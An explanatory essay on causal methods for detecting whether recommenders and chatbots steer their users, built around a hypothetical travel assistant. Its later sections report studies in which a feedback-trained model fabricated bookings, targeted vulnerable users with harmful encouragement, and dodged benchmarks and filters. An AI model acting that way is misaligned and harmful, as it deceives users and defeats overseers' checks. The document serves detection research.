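# Causal methods for detecting that a deployed AI system is steering its users

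## What steering means and how a causal comparison can detect it

Recommender systems pick the videos, posts and products that a person sees. Chatbots answer questions and increasingly advise people on what to buy. Both can change what people believe, choose and do. Steering is a systematic change of this kind that the system causes, measured against a stated alternative, such as a chronological feed or an assistant without the suspected behaviour. To find out whether a deployed system is steering people, researchers pose as users and record what it shows them, withhold the system from a random group, recruit people for experiments, reanalyse logs, or look inside the model. Whatever the method, a claim of steering is causal, so it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

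An imaginary travel chatbot helps people find and book hotels. Why do a quarter of its users book rooms in one chain when that chain owns only a fifth of the rooms in the cities they visit?

Training may have rewarded the assistant for suggesting the chain. If the developer trained it on completed bookings, and a familiar brand name led to a booking slightly more often than an unfamiliar one, then training strengthened suggestions of that chain without anyone having picked it. This is learned influence. The influence is intended if the chain pays a commission and the operator instructed the assistant to favour it, or if the assistant itself makes the suggestions for their effect on the user. Anyone who alleges intended influence has to say whether the intention is the operator's or the system's. The third explanation, often the right one, is that users wanted that chain because they collect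 its loyalty points or their employer has a contract with it. The bookings are then a demand-driven outcome, and the assistant steered nobody.

Influence can be both learned and intended. An operator may notice that training has led a system to influence its users and keep that influence because it is profitable. A system may also have learned in training to make suggestions in order to get a booking. Distinguishing learned from intended influence requires formal tests of intention as well as evidence of an effect.

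Real assistants respond to things other than the quality of the hotel. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had twelve language models choose among five hotels and randomized each hotel's rating, price, chain affiliation, place in the list and several other features. A top guest rating raised the chance of a recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0 points. Place in the list, which carries no information about the hotel, had an effect worth about $12 a night. The models' stated reasons only imperfectly matched the weights implied by their choices, so the travel assistant's explanation for recommending the chain would be weak evidence of why it did so.

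### Potential outcomes and the choice of baseline

Suppose a user is planning a weekend in Lisbon. Let Y(1) be 1 if she would book the chain when using the assistant as it is, and 0 if she would book something else. Let Y(0) be the same outcome under the alternative. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes, and the causal effect of the assistant on her is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). If she would have booked the chain either way, the effect is zero, however strongly the assistant recommended it.

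Nobody can observe both numbers, since she takes the trip only once. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, give the example of ten people, five of whom receive a treatment. Even if we care only about these ten and record each person's outcome, the average effect remains uncertain, because we observe only one of each person's two possible outcomes. A study can estimate an average effect over many users, but it cannot identify which of them the assistant influenced. An average near zero is possible even if the assistant pushed some users towards the chain and others away from it.

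Y(0) is also undefined until someone specifies the alternative. The counterfactual baseline is what the same users would have seen, believed or done under that alternative. For the travel assistant, comparing it with the same assistant minus the instruction to favour the chain isolates the effect of the operator's instruction, but any learned influence is present in both versions and cancels out. An investigator who used only this baseline could find no effect in an assistant that steers heavily because of its training. Comparing with a model trained without the booking reward would pick up the learned part. Comparing with an ordinary search engine would measure the combined effect of all the differences between the two systems, including the effect of talking to a chatbot.

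The numbers can move a good deal with the baseline. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When a chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored titles, 61.2% of participants chose one. The size of the effect depends on what one subtracts:

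| Alternative | Share choosing a sponsored book | Difference from 61.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Choice at random | 20% | 41.2 points |
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 38.8 points |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 34.4 points |

The bottom row isolates the effect of the instruction to persuade, because the interface and the placement are the same in both groups. Because sponsorship was random, sponsored books were on average no more attractive than the others, so demand cannot explain the excess. The hotel chain's rooms may differ in appeal from other rooms, so its one-fifth share of the rooms is a poor stand-in for the share users would have booked by themselves. The five-point excess over that share is so far only a reason to look further.

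*Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which tested language models that had a sponsored option to recommend, provides an even starker case. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended the sponsored option 45% of the time. The most effective rewrite of the operator's standing instructions reduced this to 26%, and a short request for a comparison, added by the user, reduced it to zero. The original rate is therefore 19 percentage points above one baseline and 45 above the other, and although both differences are correct, neither means much unless its baseline is stated.

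### What the system shows, what users do, what they believe

Studies of steering measure different things, which are easy to confuse. Baig and colleagues measured what assistants recommend, and no traveller booked anything in their audit. If an assistant puts the same chain at the top of every list and users scroll past it, the display is biased but behaviour does not change. A booking record shows what people did, but not whether the order of the list, the wording or the price caused it.

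A change in users' choices need not come with a change in their beliefs. Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, depending on the condition, with no statistically significant differences between conditions. The chatbot therefore had a very large effect on which book people took but no detectable effect on how much they valued it. Salvi and colleagues read this as a sign of real conviction, because people who had merely complied would have taken the cash. That may be right, but if many of the books would have suited a participant about equally well, persuasion could swap one for another without convincing anybody, and the keep rate would look the same. Participants in the chat conditions were also no more confident than the search group that the book was a good fit for them.

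People can also be steered without noticing it. Only 22.3% of the people whom the chatbot was openly pushing reported any bias. If hotel guests are similar to book buyers in this respect, a survey asking the travel assistant's users whether they felt steered would miss most of a large effect.

### Confounding, and what randomization removes

Comparing the assistant's users with people who book elsewhere can suggest steering where there is none. If business travellers use the assistant more than other people do and also like the chain, the assistant's users will book the chain more often even if the assistant has no influence. This is confounding, which occurs when some other factor affects both who uses the system and what they do.

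Click counts are especially likely to overstate the influence of recommenders, because recommenders are built to predict what people already want. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, describe a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon, sees a hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. A simple count would attribute that click to the recommender, but someone who needs gloves in winter may well need a hat too, and might have searched for one a minute later. The researchers therefore searched the browsing logs of 2.1 million people for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct demand for the items recommended beside them stayed flat. They found more than 4,000 such products, and estimated that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway. This shows that a simple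 count can be far off, but the logs date from 2013 and 2014, and the figure should not be applied to chatbots.

According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), randomization "eliminates unmeasured confounding". If a coin flip decides who gets the assistant, business travellers and loyalty-card holders each make up about the same share of both groups, as do people with any trait that nobody recorded. The difference between the group averages is then an unbiased estimate of the assistant's average effect, subject to chance variation, provided one user's assignment does not affect another's outcome.

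Athey and Imbens point out that people who agree to take part in an experiment may differ from those who refuse, so the estimate may not apply to everyone else. Random assignment also doesn't show why the effect occurs. If the experiment shows that the assistant adds five points to the chain's bookings, demand alone can't explain them, but the cause of the increase could still be a commission or a quirk of training.

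### People who ignore their assignment

Some of the people assigned the assistant by the coin flip will never open it. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcomes between the groups as assigned, whether or not anyone kept to the assignment. Dropping the people who never opened the assistant would reintroduce confounding, because those who choose to open a travel assistant are not a random selection.

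Comparing people by assignment dilutes the assistant's effect, because some of the assigned group never use it. If 40% of that group use the assistant, it raises their chance of booking the chain by five percentage points, and nobody in the other group has access, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. That is the relevant number for an operator deciding whether to offer the assistant, but it understates the effect on the people who use it. Dividing by 40% recovers the five points only if the offer has no effect on people who ignore it, which random assignment does not guarantee.

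### Interference

So far we have assumed that each user's outcome depends only on that user's own assignment. If one user's treatment changes another user's outcome, which is called interference, the difference between groups can be larger or smaller than the treatment's true effect.

If the assistant sends its users to the chain, the chain's rooms fill up, and some people in the comparison group who would have booked there have to go elsewhere. The gap between the groups then overstates the effect. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured a similar bias on the lodging site Airbnb. They tested a change in guest fees in two ways at once, randomizing single listings in one part of the market and whole clusters of similar listings in the other. When a single listing becomes more expensive, guests can move to a similar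 one in the other group, so the same booking counts as a loss for one group and a gain for the other. Clustering keeps most such substitutes in the same group. Comparing the two results, they attributed 32.6% of the single-listing estimate to interference, which they regard as a lower bound.

Shared training data tends to have the opposite effect, shrinking the gap between the groups. Suppose that both groups use a version of the assistant and that the developer retrains both versions on everyone's bookings. The other version then learns from the bookings that the suspect version influenced, so the gap shrinks while the influence spreads. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Brennan, Lin and Peng named this symbiosis bias and found it on a global recommender system. According to *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*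 (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025), the experiment gave some users more recently published content, and users in the control group began to consume more of it too, although nobody had altered their algorithm. The experiment assigned users by country, so friends passing posts along are unlikely to explain the increase.

Li and colleagues prove that sharing data can reverse the sign of a comparison. Their example is an algorithm that always picks whatever has done best so far. On its own it does badly, because it can settle too early on an inferior option. When it shares data with an algorithm that experiments more, it benefits from the other's experiments without having to run them, and can appear to be the better of the two. They suggest giving the apparent winner more and more of the traffic and being suspicious if overall results get worse. The theorem concerns which algorithm performs better,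 but a study of steering that subtracts one group's average from the other's has the same problem. The problem matters most for learned influence, which operates through the shared data.

Separate training data for each group would stop the leak, but each version would have less data to learn from. Clustering reduces precision. In a second Airbnb experiment, hosts were free to ignore the new price suggestions being tested, so Holtz and colleagues had to use an intention-to-treat analysis. Their best estimate was that 54% of the apparent effect came from interference, but they could not distinguish this statistically from zero because the experiment was large enough to detect only an extreme bias.

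### How many users a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For two equal groups the calculation is short. Let σ² be the variance of the outcome, δ the effect one hopes to detect, and n the number of people in each group. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). By the usual 5% convention, a difference counts as significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true effect has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Setting δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84) standard errors and solving for n gives

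n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

Since δ enters as a square, halving the effect quadruples the sample. Athey and Imbens work through a job-training programme in which earnings have a standard deviation of $6,000. An effect of $2,000 takes 282 people in total, and an effect of $1,000 takes about 1,130. (Their chapter prints 1,302 for the latter, apparently a slip, as their own formula gives the lower number.)

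Assume that 20% of users would book the chain without the travel assistant. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Detecting a rise of five percentage points takes about 1,000 users per group, and detecting a rise of two and a half points takes about 4,000. If only 40% of the assigned users open the assistant, the five-point rise becomes an intention-to-treat effect of two points, which takes nearly 6,300 users per group to detect.

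With n fixed, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest effect the study would find with the chosen power. At 500 users per group, this is about seven percentage points, so a study of that size that finds nothing has not ruled out a five-point effect. The formula also assumes independent observations, so a thousand bookings by a hundred people do not count as a thousand observations. The sample a researcher can realistically get varies enormously between methods.

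### Performative power

All this concerns the effect of one particular system on its users. A regulator may want to know something broader, namely how far a platform could move people if it chose to. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure for this, the largest average change that a platform can cause across a population by any action in a given set:

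P = sup over f of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is the current behaviour of user u, for example the hotels she books, and z_f(u) is what her behaviour would be if the platform took action f, such as reordering its lists. dist measures how far apart the two are, E averages over chance, the sum runs over all N users, and "sup" takes the largest result across actions. These are potential outcomes again, with the platform's present conduct as the baseline. Because the formula adds up distances, opposite effects on different users do not cancel out the way they can in an ordinary average effect.

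The measure grew out of work on predictions that change what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two ways a platform can come to predict its users well. It can fit its model to their present behaviour, which they call learning, or it can shift their behaviour towards something easier to predict or more profitable, which they call steering. Steering in their sense is a way of pursuing a goal, so it is narrower than steering in the sense of any systematic effect. Their "learning" also differs from learned influence, since a model fitted only to past bookings may still change future ones. They show that performative power caps what a firm can gain from shifting its users, so a firm with no such power can do no better than fit its model to existing behaviour.

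The effect of any single action in the set is a lower bound on P, the largest possible effect. Hardt and colleagues take one such bound from an earlier study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, which compared advertisements on either side of the score cutoff between the top slot and the next one down. Moving an advertisement from slot 2 to slot 1 added 0.0048 clicks per display, an increase of about 21% over the slot 2 average of 0.02326. So P is at least 0.0048 for a search engine that can swap the two slots, as long as one user's clicks do not affect another's.

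Bolder actions give higher bounds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a later browser-extension experiment in which consistently ranking a result lower changed the traffic to the first position by as much as 66%. They use this figure to estimate roughly how much Google could influence traffic to a shopping site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, 70% of them while it ranks in the top two results. They multiply 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.66, then by another 0.8 to allow for a somewhat weaker effect in second place, and get about 30% of the site's traffic. The traffic shares are assumptions, so the result illustrates the method and is not a finding about any actual site.

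Performative power describes a capacity. Hardt and colleagues propose it as a way to flag markets that deserve a closer look, and they state explicitly that showing harm takes further argument. Showing that a system has steered its users also takes further evidence. A travel assistant might be able to shift a third of all hotel bookings and still have left the chain's share exactly what it would have been based on its guests' loyalty cards.

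## Telling learned, intended and requested influence apart

A randomized experiment can show that the travel assistant increases the chain's bookings, but the result would be the same whether the effect was a by-product of training, the operator ordered it, or the assistant recommends the chain in order to get the booking. Some users may even have asked for the influence. If a traveller tells the assistant to talk her out of booking another hostel, it is doing its job when it tries to change her mind.

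### Four axes of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the disagreement has carried over into computer science. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the competing definitions along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if influencing them raises the reward it receives in training. If the developer rewards the assistant for completed bookings, and users book sooner once they think independent hotels are risky, the assistant has an incentive to make independent hotels sound risky. Researchers look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the system's decisions, relevant facts about the world and the reward, and arrows from causes to effects. The system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from a decision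 through that thing to the reward. Here the path runs from the recommendation through the user's opinion of independent hotels to the rewarded booking.

The strength of a system's incentive to influence users depends on how much power it has over them and how many steps ahead it is trained to optimize. A recommender can't get someone addicted with a single video, but one that optimizes over many steps might do so over many videos. Even without such an incentive, a language model that learns by imitating internet text can pick up manipulative phrasing because the text contains so much of it.

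Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is influencing them. Carroll and colleagues argue that manipulation requires some covertness, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. They leave open what the person must be unaware of, which could be how the system decides, how its developers trained it, or that a system is operating at all. Covertness is hard to measure with surveys, because asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes.

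Judging whether influence is harmful again requires choosing a baseline. The simplest is the person's state before using the system, but this counts every change as harm, even though people change anyway and a news reader who learns something has changed for the better. Comparing with a world without the recommender is more sensible, but requires specifying what would replace it. Which changes count as harmful is a value judgement and can't be settled by measurement.

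Intent is the hardest of the four to establish, and it is easy to confuse with incentive. A system can have an incentive to influence users and never act on it, because it had too little data or training, the model is too small, or training produced another strategy that worked well enough. The travel assistant, for example, may never have disparaged an independent hotel during training, so no reward strengthened the habit. To separate systematic pursuit from accident, Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system only if its behaviour can be understood as the product of reasoning or planning about some objective. A recommender that shows random items to gather data will sometimes show a manipulative one, and a definition without intent would count that as manipulation if the item was also covert and harmful and increased the reward. A definition that includes intent needs a way to measure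 it, and in 2023 researchers had not agreed on one.

### An outcome guaranteed in advance

Alice waters her plants. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not bother, so she waters them in order to make them grow. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) base their definition of intention on this idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. A system intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the system once it, too, was guaranteed to cause that outcome.

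The definition separates aims from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if the payout were guaranteed. He therefore intended the payout and not the damage to the car, even if he knew the car would burn. The definition also counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to resist being switched off, since it could skip either step if that step's result were guaranteed. Changing a user's opinion can therefore be intended even if it is only a step towards a booking.

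Two refinements deal with harder cases. The first is needed because people often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and she may keep giving even if one of these is guaranteed without it. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative just as good, and count everything in the set as intended. The charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives, is not in the set because guaranteeing it changes nothing. The second refinement deals with luck. If a viewer falls asleep with the app running, the recommender gets credit for viewing time that it would have got whatever it showed, so it did not intend that viewing. The refined definition therefore counts outcomes as intended only in particular circumstances, and again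 includes only the smallest set that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good.

In symbols, let π be the system's actual policy, π̂ an alternative and U its reward. The system intends the outcomes Y in circumstances W if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y in W fixed as π would have made it]

and no smaller Y or W satisfies the inequality. Take a recommender whose users like either comedy or drama, with equal probability. They watch anything that matches their taste, and they also watch addictive content whatever their taste. Always showing addictive content earns a reward of 1 per user. Always showing comedy earns 0.5 on average, because drama lovers switch off. Now fix the outcome so that drama lovers watch regardless. Showing only comedy then earns 1 as well, so the inequality holds, and the recommender that shows addictive content intended the drama lovers to watch.

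However, a recommender that matches each user's taste also earns 1, so by the same calculation it intends its users to watch. The test identifies the outcome a system acts to bring about, which can be the same for manipulative and non-manipulative systems. A positive result supports a charge of manipulation only with evidence about the means the system used or what the user had asked for.

The definition also makes the difference between incentive and intention exact. Ward and colleagues prove that a system can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through the outcome to its reward, which is the condition for an incentive. If a diagram contains such a path, the intention is possible, but whether it exists depends on why the system chose its policy.

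Since nobody can read a deployed system's beliefs and rewards directly, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an evaluator fixes the outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the system would choose the best available policy under every such intervention and would change its policy only when it gains by doing so.

### The hotel assistant under the test

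An investigator could run the same conversation about a weekend in Lisbon twice, adding the second time that the user has already booked a room with the hotel chain. If the assistant recommends the chain only in the first run, this suggests that its recommendations were aimed at getting the booking.

That comparison is too weak by itself, because any sensible assistant stops recommending hotels to someone who has already booked one. A third version of the conversation, in which the user has booked an independent hotel, distinguishes the possibilities.

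| The user has already booked | Assistant that aims to find the user a room | Assistant that aims at bookings for the chain | Assistant that mentions the chain out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Recommends hotels, perhaps the chain | Recommends the chain | Recommends the chain |
| A room in the chain | Stops | Stops | Carries on |
| A room in an independent hotel | Stops | Suggests switching to the chain | Carries on |

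Language models vary their answers from run to run, so one conversation with each version is weak evidence. If the assistant promotes the chain in about half of its conversations, detecting a change of 20 percentage points with 80% power takes about 100 conversations per version, and detecting a change of five points takes about 1,600. Running these conversations is cheaper than recruiting travellers. However, results from repeating the Lisbon conversation apply mostly to Lisbon, so a general claim requires testing many different trips.

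### Trials on a video game and on language models

The clearest example is from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs to the right past obstacles and collects a coin. Earlier researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran on to the end. So it was not running to get the coin, although during training nobody could have told that aim apart from reaching the end. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course for the coin.

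Ward and colleagues then tried the test on OpenAI's GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended him to get help. In another trial, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It gave hints about a long yellow fruit, stopping when the user mentioned bananas unprompted but continuing when the user suggested an apple. The apple serves the same purpose as the independent hotel in the table. These are single conversations, so they show how to apply the test but don't measure how often GPT-4 has any given intention.

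Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, turned the idea into multiple-choice benchmarks. For example, a model might suggest a painkiller to a user with a headache. The question then adds that the user has already taken one, and the model chooses again. It scores a point for a helpful intention if both answers are helpful and the second differs from the first. Within each model family, larger models scored higher, and the largest, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scored nearly perfectly.

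A second benchmark in the follow-up tested whether models intentionally recommend unethical means. A user wants a better job, and in one version the only suitable job is her boss's. If a model advises spreading rumours about the boss in that version but not when other jobs are open to her, it chose the rumours as a means to the job. None of the models did this consistently. Two small Llama chat models usually picked the unethical option in both versions. Because they did not adapt, the test does not count them as having that intention, even though their advice was worse than that of a model which recommends slander only when it is useful. An assistant that promotes a chain to everyone in all circumstances would pass for the same reason while steering many people.

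One weakness of the benchmarks, which the follow-up acknowledges, is that GPT-4 wrote the questions and was also among the models that answered them. Answers chosen from a short list are also much easier to score than free conversation, where someone has to judge whether a differently worded answer means something different.

### What the test can get wrong

The test needs repeatable interventions. With a chatbot, an outsider can run the same conversation again with one fact changed, provided the operator has not updated the model in between. This is far harder with a video feed, because an outsider cannot guarantee that a user will watch whatever the feed shows. The definition also requires checking every smaller set of outcomes, which is not feasible even with full access. A negative result is weak evidence against intent, because an assistant that recommends the chain both for the booking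 and for the good rating that tends to follow may not change its recommendation when only the booking would happen anyway. Alice's charity example needed a refinement for the same reason.

Another difficulty is that adding a sentence to a conversation rarely changes just one thing. Ward and colleagues found a case where the test fails for this reason. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Perhaps it had not recognized what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, or perhaps the mention led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. The hotel test has the same problem. A user who says she has booked the chain also reveals that she likes it, and the assistant may keep praising it for that reason. If she said instead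 that her employer had made the booking, the outcome would still be settled, but she would not reveal a preference.

A habit can look like an aim, which is a problem for the whole approach. The behavioural definition ascribes intention to anything that adapts when the outcome is fixed, so on a literal reading a thermostat intends the room to be warm. An assistant that learned from transcripts of human travel agents might stop recommending hotels after a booking only because the agents did. Unfamiliar situations help to distinguish habits from aims. If the user mentions that her reservation will lapse at midnight, an assistant that aims at bookings should urge her to confirm it, while one that only imitates agents would have few relevant transcripts to draw on. But a large enough collection of habits would produce the same behaviour as an aim in every situation anyone thinks to test, and the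 difference may not matter much to the people being influenced.

### The operator's intention needs other evidence

Evidence of what the operator wanted lies outside these conversations, in the assistant's standing instructions, the commission contract with the chain, the training reward specification, and staff messages about the effect on bookings. Records showing that the company discovered an unplanned effect and kept it for the commissions also count.

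Either the operator or the assistant can intend the influence without the other intending it. If the operator orders the assistant to name the chain first in every list, and the assistant follows the rule blindly, only the operator intends the influence. If the operator rewards completed bookings and never thinks about brands, the assistant could come to aim at bookings for the chain without anyone at the company wanting that. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the researchers wrote the instruction to push sponsored titles, so the operator's intention was certain, whether or not the chatbot also intended the influence.

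Documents are hard to get because outside researchers seldom have access to the recommenders of large platforms, and companies have little reason to help anyone show that their products manipulate people. Attributing an intention to the system does not excuse the company. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of what they build.

### Influence learned from users' ratings

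Showing that a system learned its influence requires a different kind of evidence, a comparison between training histories. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) is still a useful model for this comparison. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training, and trained it further to win thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. A second language model played the users and supplied the ratings. In each round of training, Llama held new conversations and then learned from those with very good or very bad ratings.

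The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice on risky decisions, and politics. In the travel conversations, the assistant's booking tool always failed, but the user could not see this. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to report bookings that did not exist or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft in users who rewarded encouragement.

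At first, every simulated user gave ratings that the model could exploit. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by reducing the share of exploitable users to as little as 2%. Background details suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sound advice. It still learned to target them when the descriptions did not state that they were gullible.

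The targeting makes detection much harder. Suppose an assistant misbehaves in half of its conversations with 2% of its users and never with the rest. The overall rate is then 1%, and a random sample of 100 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no misbehaviour. In a sample of 100 conversations with the vulnerable users, the assistant would misbehave in about 50. Standard benchmarks can miss the behaviour entirely, because their questions may contain none of the cues that trigger it. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on tests for flattery and toxic language.

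Attempts to repair the model by mixing safety data into its training, up to 75% of the total, improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant then learned to divert users from booking, which is harder to notice. Taking such precautions shows that an operator does not intend the influence, but it may occur anyway.

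The experiments establish learned influence about as firmly as simulation allows, because the models before and after training differ only in that training. It is less clear whether real users would reward the same behaviour. Williams and colleagues concede that the setup for risky decisions was unrealistic, and they optimized over only one or two exchanges because longer training was unstable. Their main defence is that only a small minority of exploitable users need to reward the behaviour. Such a minority plausibly exists in the cases involving drugs and flattery, and almost certainly exists when users cannot see that a booking failed.

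The evidence does not settle whether the trained model also intended its effect on users. When it wrote out its reasoning before answering, it sometimes planned to deceive vulnerable users, nearly always justifying this as good for them. That reasoning may be a rationalization that played no part in producing the answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it. The selective treatment of vulnerable users is not decisive either, since "encourage people who sound dependent" could be a habit tied to certain cues. One could apply the intention test by telling the model that the user had already submitted a top rating and could not change it, then checking whether the flattery stopped.

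### Showing that a real system learned its influence

The natural way to test a deployed system is to keep the model from before a training change and give both versions the same requests and standing instructions. If the old assistant recommends the chain in 20% of conversations and the new one in 30%, the update caused the ten-point increase in recommendations. Measuring how much that increase affects bookings requires real users.

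Such a comparison does not show which part of the update was responsible. Companies usually change several things at once, as OpenAI did in the April 2025 GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT notably sycophantic. To isolate one cause, the developer has to train two versions from the same starting point and in the same way, except that the second lacks the suspected reward. In the hotel case, the second version would get no credit for completed bookings. If only the first version prefers the chain, the booking reward produced that preference.

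The sample size for this comparison is the number of training runs. Training involves chance, so a difference between two models may come from random variation between their runs, even if each model answers a million questions. Suppose the rate at which assistants recommend the chain has a standard deviation of four percentage points across repeated runs of one recipe. Detecting a five-point effect of the reward with 80% power then takes about ten runs of each recipe. Developers can afford this for a small model but not for a frontier model, so they will often have to rely on smaller copies or on retraining only the last stage.

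Even if the influence persists after a reward is removed, that reward may still have contributed to it. User ratings may favour the well-known brand just as bookings do, so either signal would be enough to teach the preference. Or the preference may come from the text that the model first learned to imitate, in which a famous chain appears more often than a guesthouse in Lisbon. Models trained with and without the reward would then share the preference, and only a comparison with a model trained on different text would reveal the text's effect. Carroll and colleagues add that influence can also arise outside training in the narrow sense. A company that repeatedly retrains and adjusts its system, and keeps whichever version earns the most, can select for manipulative strategies even if each round of training rewards only immediate clicks.

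### When behaviour does not reveal what users wanted

Repeat visits to the chain don't necessarily show that its guests like it. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, such behaviour is no evidence of whether a user sees her own experiences accurately.

Their user chooses again and again among several options, each of which turns out well with a fixed probability that she does not know. Call this probability μ for a given hotel. She updates her beliefs after every stay, and for the next trip she draws a plausible value for each hotel from those beliefs and picks the highest, a strategy known as Thompson sampling. A biased user updates in the same way but misperceives her stays. She registers a good stay as good with probability u and a bad stay as good with probability v, so the hotel seems to her to turn out well with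 probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

If the chain satisfies her 60% of the time and an independent hotel 80% of the time, and she remembers half of her bad nights as fine (u = 1 and v = 0.5), then the chain seems to satisfy her 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 80% of the time, and the independent 90%. An unbiased traveller with the same initial beliefs, in a city where the two hotels really do satisfy her 80% and 90% of the time, receives the same impressions with the same probabilities. The two women therefore make the same choices with the same probabilities, however long one watches. Any rule that guesses from choices alone which of them is biased will be wrong about one of them at least half the time. In simulations of up to 800 choices, standard classifiers got 50% right, while an observer who also saw the outcomes could tell the users apart.

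The assumptions are narrow. The bias never changes, outcomes are either good or bad, both users follow Thompson sampling from the same starting beliefs, and the observer sees neither the outcomes nor anything the users say. In the example, the bias does not lead to the wrong hotel, because the independent still seems better. But the reasoning also works if u and v differ between hotels. If the traveller forgets only the chain's bad nights, the chain's apparent share of good nights rises from 60% to 80%, equal to the independent's. The source of the distortion does not matter either. If the assistant's flattering descriptions made those nights seem fine in retrospect, a steered guest would behave exactly like an unsteered one who stays at a better hotel.

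The theorem does not cover confirmation bias, where people discount bad experiences more heavily the surer they already are. It is not known whether choices alone can expose this bias, but Biechy and colleagues show that intervention can. They let the observer force a run of bad outcomes on one option. An unbiased user then gives up on that option, while a user with a strong enough bias keeps returning to it. In simulations, this separated the two types after 16 rounds when the observer could also dictate the user's choices, and after 27 when it had to wait for the user to choose the option. The same intervention can be useless against a fixed bias. If v = 0, bad stays always register as bad, so forced failures affect both users in the same way. Biechy and colleagues say that so many failures in a row would drive real travellers away, and that fabricated outcomes should be off limits.

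Studies of steering can work around the theorem by using information it leaves out. Ratings from guests who never used the assistant help to show how good the hotel chain is. If the assistant is distorting choices, a random group denied access to it should come to choose differently from the group that has it. Investigators can also ask people what they want before the system can influence them. A traveller who says at the outset that she collects the chain's loyalty points has explained her booking. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and whether they approve of a change in themselves after it has happened. Such answers are weaker evidence if the user has already spent a year talking to the assistant, since it may have partly shaped her wishes.

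### Objective or effect in EU law

Whether an investigator has to prove intention depends on what the proof is for. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, so proof of effect is enough for that part of the prohibition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal lacked the word "effect", and lawmakers added it so that the ban would also cover unintended distortion. The distortion must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

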